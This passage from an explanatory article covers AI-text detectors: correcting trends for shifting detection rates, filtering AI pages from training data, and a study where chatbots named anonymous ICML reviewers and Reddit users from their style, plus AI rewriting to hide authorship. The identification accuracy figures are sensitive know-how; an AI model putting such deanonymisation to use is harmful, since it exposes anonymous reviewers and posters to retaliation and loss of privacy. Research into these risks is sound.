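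The accuracy of a trend depends mostly on whether the detector's error rates stay the same. A constant FPR can be measured on old texts and subtracted, as Isley and colleagues could do with admissions essays from before ChatGPT. Changes in the detection rate are harder to correct for. Suppose 30% of submissions are AI-written in each of two years, but the detector detects 97% of them in the first year and only 70% in the second, because writers have moved to a new chatbot. The flagged share would fall from about 29% to 21%, although the true share had not changed. Researchers can guard against this by testing the detector every year on text from the chatbots then in use and on an archive of old human writing.

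### Filtering training data

Companies that train language models on web pages may want to remove the AI-generated ones. Suppose that 31% of a million pages are AI-written, close to the share that Desai and colleagues cite for text on better-quality web pages in August 2026. A detector that catches 97% of AI text with an FPR of 0.01% would leave about 9,300 AI pages, or 1.3% of the remaining pages, and discard about 70 human ones. The best of the small open models that Goedecke tested caught 56% of AI text with an FPR of 2.5%, so it would leave about 136,000 AI pages, or about 17% of the remaining pages, and discard about 17,000 human ones.

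Missed AI text is usually the more serious error here, since a company can lose a few per cent of its human pages without much harm. Those losses matter more if they fall mainly on one genre or dialect, because the new model would learn less from that kind of writing. A company can look for this by comparing discard rates across different kinds of pages published before ChatGPT, because nearly every flag on those pages is a mistake. Price also matters at this scale. Checking a million pages of about 750 words would cost $376,000 at Pangram's list price and $27,000 with GPT-6.1 Sol, while a small open model would cost only the computing time.

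### Identifying the human author

The general-purpose models that match specialised detectors can also identify many human writers. Desai and colleagues slightly changed their detection prompt and asked the models which person had written a text, without giving them web access, writing samples or a list of candidates. The main test used 15,136 unpublished peer reviews from 2020, written by 3,342 reviewers for ICML, a large machine learning conference. ICML had never revealed who wrote which review. Hal Daumé III, one of the conference's programme chairs, ran these experiments alone so that the other researchers never saw the reviews.

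Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49% and GPT-6.1 Sol for 22%. Adding the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers to the prompt raised Fable 5.2's score on a sample of 2,000 reviews from 55% to 76%. It could not have scored above 84%, because some reviewers had opted out of the list.

Fable 5.2's stated confidence helps to separate its right guesses from its wrong ones, which increases the harm the guesses could do. On newly published texts, it was right 87% of the time when it was at least 25% confident. It was both wrong and at least 80% confident in only 0.3% of its answers. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused fewer than 2% of the requests.

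People who have written a lot in public are the easiest to identify from their writing. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers whom it rated as completely unfamiliar and 76% of those it rated as very familiar. It also identified the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the past year. They can't undo this by deleting their posts, because a model already trained on those posts keeps what it learned.

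An editor can ask a chatbot whether an anonymous review was written by AI without revealing the reviewer's name. But if someone asks the chatbot who wrote the review, it might be able to identify the reviewer, and the author whose paper was criticised also has a copy to ask about. A specialised detector such as Pangram doesn't offer to name the writer, although its operator still receives the text. An open detector run on the conference's own computers avoids both problems.

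Rewriting a text with AI helps hide who wrote it. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon disguise the style of a second set of private reviews, mostly by members of their own team, while keeping the content. The share of reviews whose writer Opus 5.5 and Argon could identify fell from about 41% to 15%. But the rewritten reviews are AI prose, so a reviewer who uses a chatbot to stay anonymous risks being flagged at any conference that checks its reviews for AI.
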